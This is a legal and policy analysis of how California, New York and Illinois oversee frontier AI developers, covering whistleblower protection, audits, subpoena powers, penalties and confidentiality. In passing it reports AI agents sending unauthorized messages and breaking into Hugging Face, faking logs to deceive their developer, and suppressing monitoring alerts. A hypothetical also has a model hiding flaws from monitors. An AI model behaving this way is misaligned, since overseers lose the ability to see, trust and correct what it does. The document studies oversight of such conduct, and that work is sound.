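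The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both its framework and the model's risk rating, as legislators intended. But the dispute depended on what OpenAI had meant by a sentence in its own framework, and on test evidence that only its staff had seen in full. An office could prevent some of these disputes by reading each framework when it comes out and asking the company to clarify ambiguous sentences before the company has a model to release.

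### Employees

Employees can tell officials what really happened in a test. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if they reasonably believe that the developer has violated the law or its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

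In the March example, a biologist on the company's testing team who knew that it had skipped a group could tell the attorney general and be protected. She wouldn't have to show that anyone was in danger, because skipping a promised step is a violation. A server engineer who overheard the same thing isn't a covered employee, but California's general whistleblower law protects workers who report a violation of any law to a government agency. If the company had kept its promises and the model still seemed dangerous, the new protection would cover the biologist, but the engineer would probably have no protection.

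AI companies often hire contractors to test their models, but according to the California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, amendments removed contractors from the bill's protections.

SB 53's new protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who can act on the problem. It leaves out Cal OES, even though that agency receives developers' incident reports. An employee who wants to warn Cal OES of a danger that isn't a violation would be safer telling the attorney general, who may pass the report to other state agencies.

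If a covered employee shows that a disclosure probably contributed to a punishment such as being fired, the company must meet the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence" to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether refusing would discourage other employees from speaking up.

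Large developers in California must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations inside the company. They must update the reporting employee monthly on the investigation and share the reports quarterly with directors and officers, except any whom the employee accused. A system like this might have helped the OpenAI team that noticed its agents' unauthorized messages before the break-in at Hugging Face, but only if someone had recognized the messages as a sign of catastrophic risk.

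Illinois offers similar protection. According to LegiScan, it also amended its general whistleblower law to protect people who disclose violations of the AI act in good faith.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers directly to come forward in September 2026, about two months before she announced the enforcement unit reported by EconoTimes. The RAISE Act doesn't protect whistleblowers, but New York's general labor law is fairly strong. It covers former employees and individual contractors as well as current employees, and it protects reports of substantial dangers to the public as well as violations. Workers usually must try to tell their employer before going to a public agency, which may discourage those who fear for their jobs. Many AI employees live in California, so a worker may need a lawyer to find out which state's protection applies.

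### Illinois's auditors

Employees come forward only when something has gone wrong and they are brave enough to report it, while auditors visit every year. From 2028, Illinois will require audits that test whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with the state's law.

According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

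The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted text of any redacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may forbid copying or taking notes. These limits reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder to check the auditor's work later.

In its report, the auditor must:

- say whether the company substantially complied, and explain every material deviation and its reasons;
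- recommend improvements;
- assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority;
- describe its methods, the information it reviewed, the people who took part and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. State officials therefore see less than the auditor they rely on. If an auditor delivered the first report on 1 September 2028, the public and the state could read the redacted copy by 1 October. The developer keeps the full version for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

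Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls these safety audits, but "compliance audits" is more accurate because the audit rules don't require the auditor to decide whether the framework is good enough. In the March example, the auditor would report that the developer had used one outside group instead of two. If the developer had only promised to use outside groups "where appropriate", the auditor might find that it had complied.

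Cooley (2026) expects auditors to go further by judging whether safeguards work and whether the company's reasoning about catastrophic risk is sound. Companies that want to reassure customers may well ask for that. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but those standards are more useful for deciding how to collect evidence than how many failed attacks on a model prove that it is safe.

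TechNet's complaint about subjective judgments has some merit here, but much less when a company's promise is precise. An auditor can check as a matter of fact whether two groups each tested a model for four weeks, and a company that wants a predictable audit can write promises that precise into its framework.

When an Illinois Senate committee discussed an early version of the bill on 13 May 2026, Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from becoming an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators responded the following week with amendments on who could audit, what the audit should include and how to protect secrets.

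Few firms qualify as auditors. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage because accounting firms may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the developers. It suggests that cybersecurity auditors could learn the subject before 2028. The best AI testers often already work with the developers, so someone will have to decide whether a research group that accepted free access or computing credits from a company has a financial interest in it.

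Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. If six auditors each worked 12 forty-hour weeks at $500 an hour (invented figures), the audit would cost $1.44 million. That is about 0.24% of revenue for a developer with $600 million and less than 0.004% for one with $40 billion. The burden on the company's safety staff may be greater, because they would have to stop testing models to answer the auditors' questions.

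An auditor's independence is hard to guarantee because the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that were badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other work that auditors could sell to their clients and creating a board to inspect audit firms. Illinois bans auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or being paid according to the audit's result, but a firm that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

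Cooley also warns companies that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators by showing where a company's practice differs from its policy, and that opponents could use the report as evidence in court. It advises developers to review how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to the audit. Officials should welcome reports that show these differences, since finding them is much of the point of an audit. But the auditor will learn less if companies route every awkward question through their lawyers.

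One critic quoted by CNHI objected that Illinois had abandoned the idea of a shared three-state framework in the first year of these laws. The burden seems modest, because the audit adds a check on duties that are nearly the same in all three states. California and New York officials could also read the published version to learn whether the company had kept promises that bind it under their own laws.

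### The audit New York dropped

New York's legislators considered requiring audits before Illinois did. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the RAISE Act as introduced would have made large developers hire third-party auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general, but legislators removed the requirement in an early amendment. Cooley treats the audit as part of the original act and says the 2026 rewrite dropped it. MultiState's account seems more likely to be right because it is more specific about when the change happened.

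California's working group had also recommended third-party audits, arguing that transparency and independent risk assessment help align companies' commercial interests with the public's. Both states instead require only that a large developer explain in its framework how it uses third parties, so the company decides how much those third parties see.

### The research center at Binghamton

New York will rely partly on academics at Binghamton University to help DIGIT review frameworks. The university's Center for AI Responsibility and Research launched in November 2026. *Binghamton University Lands Record $55 Million Commitment* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that $30 million of the center's funding comes from Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state.

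No frontier developer pays for the center, so it avoids the auditor's main conflict of interest. But the state's share is capital funding, which normally pays for buildings and equipment, and the center will also need ongoing money for salaries. SUNY, the state university system, describes the center's purpose as foundational technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI. Researchers build careers on new results, which they won't get from checking a company's revised framework for missing promises. DIGIT may need its own staff for that routine work and could save the center's scientists for questions such as whether a company's test for biological risk measures anything useful.

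The center could also repeat some of the tests that companies describe in their transparency reports. If a developer reported that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests, scientists with an ordinary customer account could send the model 300 such requests and count the refusals. If it refused only 240, or 80%, DIGIT would have good reason to ask how the company got its figure. However, companies sometimes block accounts that send such requests, and the RAISE Act doesn't require them to make an exception for the center.

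### The proposed RAISE Act 2.0

New York's RAISE Act 2.0, a bill sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright, would introduce state-licensed examiners and limits on computing power. The examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Gounardes argued that recent incidents show the public can't trust big technology companies to regulate themselves.

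The bill would change which companies the strictest rules cover. A developer would qualify if it had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, whatever its revenue. For example, a startup that has spent $400 million a year for three years and sold nothing isn't a large frontier developer under present law and doesn't need a framework. The bill would cover it because its spending totals $1.2 billion.

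Companies would also report every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated, including whether they were using models to speed up the development of future ones. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research. These rules would give DIGIT early warning of developments that the current definition of a critical safety incident doesn't cover.

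PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* adds that the outside audits would be annual and that a senior officer would have to certify the company's filings. DFS already requires bank and insurance executives to sign a yearly statement on compliance with its cybersecurity rules, and executives usually ask more questions before signing such a statement.

Ben Snyder of Encode AI, who supports the bill, told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in got limited company information and only a few days for their review. He said much of what regulators know still comes from voluntary disclosures or from employees who speak up and sometimes lose their careers as a result. A licensed examiner would have a legal role and wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill.

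Licensing would also let the state set standards for examiners and remove bad ones, which answers Curran's objection better than the Illinois rules do. But it wouldn't be enough to guarantee independence, since Arthur Andersen's accountants had state licenses too. If companies chose and paid their own examiners under the bill, DIGIT would also have to inspect the examiners' work, perhaps by repeating a sample of each one's tests. That would require expert staff, and the shortage of such staff is a main reason for using outside examiners.

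DIGIT could apply the computing limits to training and to automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to stop dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York. Snyder defends the limits as a way to stop companies from developing models faster than safety work can keep up.

Such a limit would be hard to enforce, because DIGIT can't measure a company's computing power from outside. Many developers also train their models in other states, so they would probably challenge New York's authority over a data center in Texas. A court order restricting deployment in New York would be easier to defend in court, but it wouldn't cover a model that a company used only in its offices outside the state.

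New York's legislature starts a new two-year term in January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse. Unless legislators pass the bill in the last weeks of December, Gounardes and Wright will have to introduce it again.

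## Demanding more information and punishing failure to give it

An official who suspects that a company has broken a promise, or who gets a summary too vague to check, can start by asking the company. New York requires each large frontier developer to name three people whom DIGIT can contact, but they are responsible only for "receiving" inquiries, and the law doesn't require anyone to answer. Most developers will probably answer easy questions anyway, so the office's legal powers matter most when a company doesn't want to answer.

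Regulators usually have three ways to make a company provide information. They can write a rule that requires every company to file certain information. During an investigation, they can issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to produce documents or testify. Some can also examine a company routinely, inspecting its records and questioning its staff without first suspecting a violation. DIGIT can write rules, but the RAISE Act gives it no power to examine developers. It is less certain whether DIGIT can issue subpoenas.

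### New duties by rule

The New York State Senate's *§ 1429. Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets DIGIT adopt rules to carry out the act and consider extra reporting and publication duties that would help safety and transparency. Its examples include providing follow-up information about critical safety incidents and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

A rule can change what the attorney general can punish. Suppose a large developer's internal-use summary says only, in one sentence, that the risk is acceptable. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to send a "compliant document", but this summary probably complies because the law barely specifies what a summary must contain. If DIGIT first required every summary to name the models, describe the tests and give the results, the same summary would no longer comply.

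DIGIT should write its rules as requirements to send or publish documents. The court penalties cover missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework. A company that refused to attend a meeting required by rule wouldn't clearly have done any of those things.

DFS has a good model in Part 500, its cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers. A company that reports a cyber incident must promptly give the department any information it requests about the incident, and must send updates as it learns more. It must also provide the documents behind its security program on request. DIGIT could copy the incident provisions almost unchanged. If the break-in at Hugging Face had counted as a critical safety incident under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the accounts its models entered on four other services once it learned of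 them, and answer questions about the messages its staff had seen in May.

Rules take time, though, because DIGIT must give notice and take public comments, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. New York agencies normally allow at least 60 days for comments. If DIGIT proposed a rule on summaries on 1 February 2027, it couldn't adopt the rule before 2 April, and the first summaries should arrive by 30 April. New York also allows temporary emergency rules, which take effect immediately, but an agency must show that waiting would harm the public interest.

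DIGIT also can't use a rule to give itself powers that the legislature withheld. In 1987, New York's highest court struck down a state health council's smoking restrictions because the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. A rule letting DIGIT's staff inspect a developer's computers would be open to the same objection, since the rulemaking clause mentions reporting and publication but not inspection.

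### Whether DFS can subpoena an AI developer

The RAISE Act is Article 44-B of New York's General Business Law. The New York State Senate's list of its ten sections includes none on subpoenas, inspections or examinations.

But the superintendent who heads DFS has general powers under another statute, the Financial Services Law, including the power to issue subpoenas. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 306. Attendance of witnesses; production of documents and records* (2014), the superintendent, or anyone the superintendent authorizes to conduct a hearing or investigation, can question witnesses under oath and demand any documents the superintendent considers relevant. Refusing without just cause is a misdemeanor.

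Nothing in that wording limits it to financial companies. However, the wording only provides tools for a hearing or investigation, so DFS needs separate authority to hold one. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 301*, the superintendent's powers can come from the banking and insurance laws "or any other law of this state". The question is therefore what the RAISE Act authorizes.

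DIGIT's power to demand information and punish failure to give it is fairly clear for registration and fees, because the act lets DIGIT impose fines after a hearing. If DIGIT suspected that a private developer had left a 12% investor off its disclosure statement, it could call a hearing, and the superintendent could subpoena the share records.

The case is weaker for incident reports, internal-use summaries and frameworks, because only the attorney general can seek penalties over them. DFS's fraud unit can investigate suspected misconduct under laws that give the superintendent "investigatory or enforcement powers", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 404*. A developer's lawyers would argue that the superintendent has no such powers over a late incident report. DIGIT could reply that the act tells it to review incident reports, and it can't review one properly without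 asking what the company left out. A judge could accept either argument.

Legislators have written subpoena powers into other laws when they wanted them. Another article of the General Business Law, published by the New York State Senate, expressly gives the attorney general such a power, and Public.Law's *N.Y. Banking Law Section 38* contains one for investigations of banks. This helps the developer's argument a little, but the banking power is much older than the Financial Services Law, so it doesn't show that legislators thought the general power was too narrow.

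Either way, a subpoena can take a long time to produce an answer, because a developer can ask a court to cancel it and DFS may have to ask a court to enforce it. An official who needs to know tonight whether a model is still running on outside servers can't wait that long. The legislature could at least settle the dispute over authority by adding a sentence to the RAISE Act.

Alston & Bird describes DFS as having "direct regulatory authority" over large AI developers. That description fits its control over forms, fees and rules, but most of the department's general powers don't apply to AI companies. The table compares them with the definitions in the New York State Senate's *§ 104. Definitions* (2014), the fines in the New York State Senate's *§ 408. Civil penalty* (2014) and the court orders in Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 309*.

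| General power of the superintendent | What it covers | Does it reach a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena witnesses and documents | Hearings and investigations | Probably for registration and fees; arguable for everything else |
| Make a company bring its records to a hearing after a simple notice | Companies that DFS regulates under the financial, banking or insurance laws | Probably not |
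| Investigate matters affecting consumers | Financial products and services | Not for an ordinary AI model |
| Fine a company up to $1,000 or $5,000 | Mainly financial fraud and breaches of the Financial Services Law | No, but the RAISE Act has its own daily fine |
| Ask a court to order a company to stop | Breaches of the financial, banking or insurance laws | No |

Some technology groups own a licensed payments company, which DFS regulates. That gives the department power over the payments business but doesn't make the group's AI laboratory a financial company.

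### What Cal OES can demand

California has a general investigation law that is broader than New York's. Under *Government Code section 11180* (Public.Law), the "head of each department" may investigate matters under the department's jurisdiction. Their powers under *Government Code section 11181* (Public.Law) include inspecting and copying records, issuing subpoenas and sending written questions.

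It is unclear whether the director of Cal OES can use them. Cal OES is an office within the governor's office, and its director has the powers of "a head of an office", according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). Cal OES could argue that its size effectively makes it a department. A developer could answer that the legislature chose the word "department" and that SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

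A clear power to demand records would have been useful in August 2026, when a Cal OES official told legislators that the Hugging Face attack hadn't met the reporting threshold. Whether it met the threshold depended partly on whether the models had deceived OpenAI, and OpenAI held the records that could show this. Outside researchers published the evidence of faked logs 16 days later. With that power, Cal OES could have asked for the logs before it reached a view.

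### What attorneys general can demand

The attorneys general have much firmer powers and have already used them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, heads the state's Department of Justice, so the general investigation law clearly applies to him. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena also covered other cybersecurity incidents.

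Bonta sued about seven weeks later. He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI had given his office little beyond blog posts, other already public material and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta also accuses the company of withholding the full list of incidents it knew about. OpenAI responded that it had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to do so.

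Those are allegations, and a company may have good reason to redact technical details that could help hackers. But the dispute shows that a subpoena can work slowly even for an office with experienced litigators and undisputed authority. The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get the documents, because each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other and a judge can punish a refusal.

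New York's attorney general, Letitia James, did not need the RAISE Act to investigate OpenAI either. On 12 June 2026, her office served the company with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). The subpoena covered advertising, health data, children, deep learning models and company policies, among other subjects.

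State law has long let the attorney general issue subpoenas to investigate repeated or persistent illegality in business. The RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*. Once the act is in force, James could therefore probably subpoena a developer she suspects of breaking it repeatedly.

DIGIT can also seek answers indirectly, through the attorney general. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* requires the office to consider sending incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general, whose lawyers could then demand the records behind them. The drawback is that a technical question becomes a legal investigation. An engineer who would have explained a strange test result to DIGIT by phone may instead have to clear every sentence with a law firm.

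A state doesn't need a frontier AI law to start such an investigation. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for its safety protocols, records of its models' behavior and an account of the damage from the Hugging Face attack, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. That is more than Cal OES or DIGIT would get from a standard incident report. Alabama and 14 other states with Republican attorneys general had already told the company to preserve its records.

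Attorneys general usually start asking for information after something has gone wrong. The Alabama attorney general's office would not have known to request OpenAI's test records in May, when the unauthorized messages began.

### The penalties in New York and California

New York divides punishment between DIGIT, which handles registration, and the attorney general. *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets DIGIT, after notice and a hearing, fine a large developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a disclosure statement or correct false information. DIGIT can also order the developer to pay any cost assessment it owes.

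The attorney general pursues other violations in court. The New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

The table shows the most a large developer could owe if a court imposed the maximum penalty and treated each missed document as a separate violation.

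| Failure | New York | California | New York maximum as a share of $500 million revenue | As a share of $40 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered for a year | $365,000 | No duty to register | 0.073% | 0.0009% |
| One unreported incident | $1 million | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.0025% |
| Four missed quarterly summaries | $10 million | $4 million | 2% | 0.025% |

New York's penalty for the four summaries is $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. A developer might argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already penalized an earlier one, which would reduce the total from $10 million to $4 million. The statute doesn't settle whether that reading is correct.

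A developer that never registers may risk more than the daily fine. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer fails to "transmit" a required document, and a disclosure statement is arguably such a document. The registration section supports this reading because its fines come "in addition to any other penalty" under the act.

The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025, published in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422 — Violations* (2026), allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Legislators cut both maximums by 90 percent, to their present amounts, in the March rewrite.

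These sums wouldn't change the decisions of a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Suppose its lawyers think that reporting an incident would cost $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and that the state has a 25% chance of discovering an unreported one. The expected penalty for staying silent is $250,000 (25% of $1 million), so a company that weighed only the statutory penalty against the cost of reporting would stay silent.

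Real companies would also face angry customers, lawsuits under other laws and employees who might talk. The penalties are probably more effective against ordinary carelessness. A compliance manager who can point to a possible $3 million fine can more easily get the quarterly summary finished on time.

New York requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the court penalties apply only to large developers. If a startup with $300 million in revenue lost control of a model that injured someone and decided not to tell DIGIT, it would face no fine under the act. California's law has the same gap. New York's act also bans developers of every size from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but Davis Polk notes that it doesn't provide for enforcing that ban.

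The attorney general could still try New York's general business laws. A new state law has widened her power over unfair and abusive practices, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). She no longer has to show that a practice affects consumers or the public at large, and she can act to protect businesses as well as individuals. These changes could help in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where the direct victim was a company, but using these laws to punish a startup for not filing a form would be indirect.

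The RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue. A large developer facing a penalty may argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, such as a customer who removed a safeguard.

### The ASSET Unit and enforcement so far

James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026, the day after Bonta sued OpenAI. The unit will lead the attorney general's enforcement of the RAISE Act. It is part of her office's Economic Justice Division and will work with its internet and technology bureau, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

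The unit will also enforce laws on chatbots, data security, AI-generated performers in advertisements and fake intimate images. It will develop policy proposals and provide technical expertise to investigations elsewhere in the office. According to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), the unit was still hiring attorneys in late November and appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI.

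Those other laws could easily fill the unit's time. Thousands of businesses use chatbots or collect personal data, and their customers complain when something goes wrong. The RAISE Act covers a handful of companies, and when one of them fails to file a summary, there is no victim to complain. The unit will therefore depend on DIGIT and on the developers' employees to bring it cases.

A typical case might start when DIGIT notices that a developer's quarterly summary is a month late. DIGIT asks for it, gets no satisfactory answer and passes the file to the ASSET Unit. The unit's lawyers investigate, try to settle and, if that fails, sue. A judge then decides whether the developer violated the act and how severely. The penalty for a first offense is at most $1 million, so most cases would probably end in a settlement.

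No such case can exist before New York's law takes effect, and by early December 2026 no state had publicly collected a penalty under a frontier AI law. Attorneys general have instead relied mainly on general consumer protection laws. In his public nuisance suit against OpenAI, Bonta is asking a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

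Bonta had good reason to rely on general laws, because SB 53 provides only for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The profits from a risky practice could far exceed that amount, and a court order could change how OpenAI tests its models. But general laws are less predictable. Whether testing an AI model can be a public nuisance is a new question, and the case may take years.

The complaint also mentions a subject that the special law was supposed to cover. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If OpenAI assessed whether that raised catastrophic risk, it should have sent a summary to Cal OES. Those summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell whether it sent one.

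### Two regulators with stronger powers

DFS has far more power over banks and insurers than DIGIT will have over AI developers. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is a closer comparison in some ways, because it also oversees a new technology whose makers know much more about it than officials do. The DMV decides which companies may run driverless cars on the state's roads. The table shows its rules as they stood in 2023, when it suspended the robotaxi company Cruise. The $2,500 figure for banks comes from Public.Law's *N.Y. Banking Law Section 44*.

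| | DIGIT and frontier developers | DFS and banks or insurers | California DMV and driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Transparency about catastrophic risk | Financial soundness, consumer protection, cybersecurity | Safety on public roads |
| Permission to start | None, but large developers must register and pay | Charter or license | Separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use |
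| Examination | No routine power | Regular examinations of records and staff | No bank-style examinations; companies that mislead the DMV can lose their permits |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, for four narrow kinds of incident | 72 hours for cyber incidents, plus updates and answers to questions | 10 days for test-vehicle collisions that cause injury or damage |
| Certification | None | Top executive and security chief sign a yearly cybersecurity statement | Company certifies safety requirements when it applies |
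| Penalties | $1,000 a day, or up to $3 million per violation in court | Up to $2,500 a day for ordinary violations of banking law, more for serious ones | Mainly loss of the permit; other agencies can fine |
| Power to stop activity | None | Can revoke licenses, order a bank to stop a practice or take it over | Can suspend a permit immediately |

A bank that breaks a banking rule for a year can owe $912,500 at the lowest rate, two and a half times what an unregistered AI developer would owe. DFS settlements are often much larger. In August 2022, DFS fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million over failures in its cybersecurity and anti-money-laundering controls.

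In that case, Robinhood's crypto business had certified that it complied with Part 500. DFS staff then examined the company and found serious shortcomings in its program, which made the certificate itself a violation. If an AI developer tells DIGIT that its internal risks are low, the office has no equivalent way to check the statement, and no named executive has signed it.

The DMV got the truth from Cruise because it could take away permits the company needed. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV said Cruise showed its officials video of the first stop but not of the dragging, which the officials learned about from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. Lawyers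 hired by the company later found that its staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and hadn't mentioned the dragging.

The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. Its main reasons were that the cars weren't safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped its driverless cars across the country, and its chief executive resigned within a month. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

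Over the following year, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to a state utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and a $500,000 criminal fine. The total, a little over $2.1 million, is less than New York's maximum penalty for a single repeat violation. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the loss of its permits mattered far more than the fines.

OpenAI's public accounts of the Hugging Face attack were also incomplete at first, although the company may not have known the rest. No state agency could have suspended OpenAI's testing while officials found out what had happened. Scripps News reports that OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its model training.

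### How much power the offices should have

*Trust but Verify*, the study of California's law, supports starting with light powers, partly because AI companies have much of the relevant expertise. Examination also works better where officials know what a good result looks like. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum and its bad loans with those of similar banks, but there is no agreed number for when an AI model is safe enough to use for automated research. Without a standard, an examiner might only check that the company had filled in the right forms, and the company could then tell the public that the state had inspected it.

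Another objection is that DIGIT doesn't have enough staff. A power to examine every developer would be of little use if only two or three of them could understand what they found. If those staff wrongly stopped a model, they could do real damage, because thousands of businesses may depend on it. Those businesses might find it harder to switch than Cruise's passengers, who could call another taxi when the DMV suspended the company.

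These are good reasons not to copy banking law wholesale, but they don't justify leaving the offices unable to ask questions. Ziosi's study describes an approach in which government bodies can verify companies' claims, but under the present laws the offices mostly depend on the companies for evidence. The study argues that California will need to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

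Attorneys general across the country can already demand documents, including in states that have never passed a frontier AI law, so this power is less intrusive than it sounds. Giving it to DIGIT and Cal OES would let people with some technical knowledge ask the first questions, before a company has to decide whether it needs lawyers.

Without new legislation, DIGIT could begin by adopting Part 500's duties to answer questions about an incident and keep the department informed. It could probably also require a senior executive to sign each quarterly summary.

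The remaining changes would require legislation in New York and California. Legislators could give both offices a clear subpoena power, which would cost little. They could also extend the penalties for unreported incidents to smaller developers, perhaps with a lower maximum, since a startup's model can injure someone as easily as a large company's. Scaling the maximum to revenue would keep it from being too small for the largest developers. A limit of 1% would be $5 million for a company with $500 million in revenue and $400 million for one with $40 billion.

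A power to stop a model is harder to design. The DMV could easily suspend Cruise because the company needed a permit to use public roads, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers start work without a permit. A narrow version of the power might let DIGIT ask a judge for a temporary order when a model is causing harm and its developer refuses to act. The judge would have to hear the developer's side, which would protect it from an official's mistake, and the order could expire after a few days unless DIGIT produced more evidence.

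## Protecting, sharing and publishing what the office holds

Suppose a developer tells DIGIT in a quarterly summary that an unreleased model hid flaws from the company's monitors more often than the company's limit allows. The company wants DIGIT to keep this secret because it would show hackers where the monitoring is weak. The attorney general may want to see it because the company might have broken its framework. Legislators and voters want to know whether the law is uncovering problems like this.

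California and New York both keep some developer information confidential, let officials pass on some reports, and require an annual public report. The table compares the rules, using the text published by CounselStack and the New York State Senate.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from public-records requests | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from covered employees | Incident reports, internal-use summaries (through a faulty cross-reference) and any report sent to another government body |
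| Staff who may read internal-use summaries | Those with "a specific need to know" | Those "authorized to know" |
| What the office may pass on | Incident reports and employees' reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Who may receive it | Legislature, governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" |
| Trade secrets and security risks | Office must "strongly consider" them before sending | Office "may consider" them |
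| Annual reports begin | January 2027 | January 2028 |

The limits on staff access apply only to material about internal use. Neither law has a similar rule for incident reports, although a report about an escaped model could be just as useful to a thief. New York's limit also binds only DIGIT. If DIGIT sends a summary to another agency, the act doesn't restrict who can read it there, so DIGIT would have to set conditions before sending it.

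### What the public can request

In both states, anyone can ask a government office for its records, and the office must hand them over unless an exemption applies. An exemption lets officials refuse a request, but it doesn't generally forbid them to release the record. It also doesn't stop a judge from ordering a company to produce its own copy in a lawsuit.

According to the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the state constitution requires any new law limiting public access to come with findings that identify the interest it protects and the need to protect it. SB 53 includes such findings.

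The exemptions cover only reports "of a critical safety incident", and many worrying events don't meet that definition. Cal OES tells developers and the public that they can submit reports confidentially through its portal. But if a company voluntarily reports an event like the Hugging Face break-in, and Cal OES decides that it didn't qualify, a journalist could argue that the exemption doesn't apply. Cal OES would have other grounds for refusing the journalist's request. California's general records law protects information about critical infrastructure that companies volunteer to the agency, and it lets any agency withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. Those grounds are less certain than a specific exemption, which could make companies less willing to volunteer reports.

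New York has a similar problem with anything DIGIT collects beyond the two kinds of report. The exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements, so someone could request the list of a private developer's investors, and DFS would have to find another reason to withhold it. The same goes for answers to follow-up questions. If DIGIT writes a rule requiring them, it should have companies file the answers as amendments to the original incident report, which the exemption clearly covers. DIGIT can't create a new exemption by rule, because New York's Freedom of Information Law allows only exemptions set by statute.

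### New York's wrong section number

Section 1422(6) of the RAISE Act exempts incident reports and "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use" made under section 1421. But section 1421 covers the documents that developers publish on their websites and doesn't require any such report. The duty to send internal-use summaries to DIGIT is in section 1422.

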